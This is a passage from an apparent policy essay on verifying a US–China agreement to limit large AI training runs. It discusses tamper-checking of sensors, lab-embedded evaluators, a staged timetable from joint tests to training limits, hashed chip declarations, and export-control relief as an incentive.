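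Each side would worry that the other had doctored the devices. Suppose one side supplies 100 sensors and the other picks 20 at random to dismantle. If 10 of the 100 are doctored, the chance of finding at least one is about 90 percent. If only one is doctored, the chance is 20 percent, but the supplier would gain little from that one sensor if the other side also chose each sensor's location at random. These percentages hold only if the people who dismantle a doctored sensor notice the flaw, which is doubtful if it lies deep in a chip's design.

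The Votkinsk sensor did part of a neutral inspector's work, and monitoring equipment for AI could do more. People would still have to guard the equipment between visits, replace failed parts, decide whether a failure was an accident and choose which undeclared buildings to search. Daley similarly argues that cryptography can limit what a message reveals but cannot settle how much risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

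Good equipment would therefore give the neutral person fewer decisions to make, which could be its main political value. If a government knows that a secretariat can report only five kinds of reading, it may care less about the nationality of the person reporting them, just as the Soviet Union cared less about vetoes once the test ban text was specific.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some AI companies have offered outsiders access without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges are voluntary, so either company could withdraw access, much as a state can expel inspectors.

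The evaluators' independence will depend first on who appoints them. A company that picks and pays its own evaluators can decline to renew a difficult one's contract without telling outsiders why. An evaluator appointed for a fixed term by a government or an independent panel has less reason to soften criticism of the company.

Evaluators who test a finished model cannot tell whether the company is training another one elsewhere. To confirm a claim about compute, they would need chip inventories, records of training runs and the right to ask for more. If they report only to the company's managers, other people have to rely on those managers to act. Lucid's testers are a useful standard because they control their own plan and publish what goes wrong.

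Even a well-designed scheme would test only part of what a treaty needs, because China has no reason to believe an American evaluator's report on an American laboratory. But a company that finds it cannot protect its secrets from a friendly evaluator is very unlikely to accept a Chinese one. Negotiators would therefore learn more from the scheme's failure than from its success.

### A possible timetable

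The table shows one hypothetical order in which the United States and China could move from tests to limits, with a joint secretariat in charge. The dates are guesses.

| Step | Trigger | Who confirms it | What each side risks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint technical tests, months 1 to 9 | A fixed date | Engineers from both sides, in one report with room for dissent | Each learns which evasions the other knows about | Stop the tests, though the knowledge remains |
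| Exchanged chip declarations, months 10 to 12 | A fixed date, even if some tests are unfinished | The secretariat, which opens both lists at once | The United States reveals where its big clusters are. China reveals how many advanced chips it has, and perhaps how it got them | Stop the updates, though the lists remain known |
| Trial visits, months 13 to 18 | Receipt of both lists | Mixed teams, which report within ten days | The layout and security of the sites | Refuse further visits |
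| Monitored training runs, months 19 to 27 | An agreed number of visits with no unexplained gap | The secretariat, with equipment that both sides have examined | The size and timing of runs, and perhaps some methods | Remove the equipment within days |
| Limits on training, from month 28 | Six months of monitoring that meets the detection goal at every large declared site | The secretariat, with a named panel for disputed findings | Falling behind a rival that trains in secret | Resume training within hours |

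Joint tests come first because neither side has to reveal a working data centre. Such tests have two precedents in arms control. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which Amodo cites as a model. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately.

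The declarations are the hardest early step to reverse, so they should reveal as little as possible at first. Each government could list only its large civilian sites, most of which the other can already see from space. For every other site, it would hand over only a hash (a data fingerprint) of the entry, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the original. The rival would learn how many other sites were listed but not where they were. When the government later revealed an entry, the secretariat could recompute the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The hashes would not expose a site that the government had left out from the start, though.

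For the trial visits, each side would pick a few sites from the other's open list. The teams would check serial numbers and make sure the machines worked. They would also practise handling disagreements over minor problems, such as a miscounted rack, before they had to handle an accusation of secret training.

In the fourth step, monitoring would start with one training run of similar size on each side. After about three months, it would expand to all large declared sites for the remaining six months. Only the move to limits would depend on a judgement of how well the monitoring worked across all these sites, because that move could leave one side far behind. The agreement should also specify what happens if the monitoring misses its goal, such as three more months of work followed by a decision made in public. Otherwise, a government that did not want limits could keep finding fault with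 the sensors.

A timetable this long has serious drawbacks. If the computation needed for a given model falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of about 12 in 27 months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in month 28 could then produce a model that would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁷ at the start. The parties should therefore agree at the outset on a method for setting the threshold and calculate the number at the end. Developers would also have more than two years to rush through the runs the agreement would forbid. A government that considers those runs an immediate danger would want the limits in place before confidence had been established, which is roughly how MIRI's draft treaty works.

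### Going first, and chip export controls

The American objection to going first is that the United States is ahead. On 20 November Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A leader who believes this would see monitoring as helping the country that is behind. Daley accepts that a country has no incentive to join if its lead in AI is likely to last and to prove decisive. His proposal works only if neither side can be sure that its lead would last. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which suggests that Beijing, at least, is not sure it has lost.

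China objects that an agreement might freeze its disadvantage. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The same newspaper calls three-way nuclear talks neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. China could make the same complaint about an equal freeze on AI. A declaration could also show American officials which chips had reached China despite export controls, and help them close the route.

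A freeze on each country's total stock of chips would preserve the American lead. A common ceiling on the size of a training run would mostly restrain whoever could exceed it, which is more likely to be the side with more chips. China might therefore accept a ceiling more readily than a freeze, while the United States might prefer a freeze.

Relief from export controls is the most obvious incentive Washington could offer for Chinese openness, but the United States is tightening those controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. Its rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.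 Trump later said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none.

If relief became possible, its form would matter as much as its timing. The United States could not recall chips it had sold, and they might go on training models for years after a breach, but it could cut off remote access within hours. It could therefore let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in a monitored data centre in a country that both governments accept. China would get more computing power, the United States could withdraw it, and the secretariat could practise verification at a site that holds neither side's military secrets. China might object that American spies could reach the machines its companies were using.

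This relief could follow the trial visits. As in the Iran deal, the United States would sign the legal orders beforehand, and they would take effect when the secretariat confirmed the visits. Further relief could come in instalments during the monitored runs. China has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and it could reverse that concession just as easily.

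Washington may not be able to wait long before making the offer. Asia Times (2026) reports that Trump pointed out that China makes chips too, and that Chinese commentators argue the controls only speed up the country's drive for self-sufficiency. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has also suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go on sale to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If he allows those sales without asking for anything in return, his negotiators will have less to trade.

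China also has reason to doubt an American offer. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to keep his promises. A later president could also cancel relief granted only by executive order, as Trump did with Iran. So China might ask Congress to approve the terms before opening any data centre to inspection, which would give opponents in Washington a chance to block the agreement at its third step.
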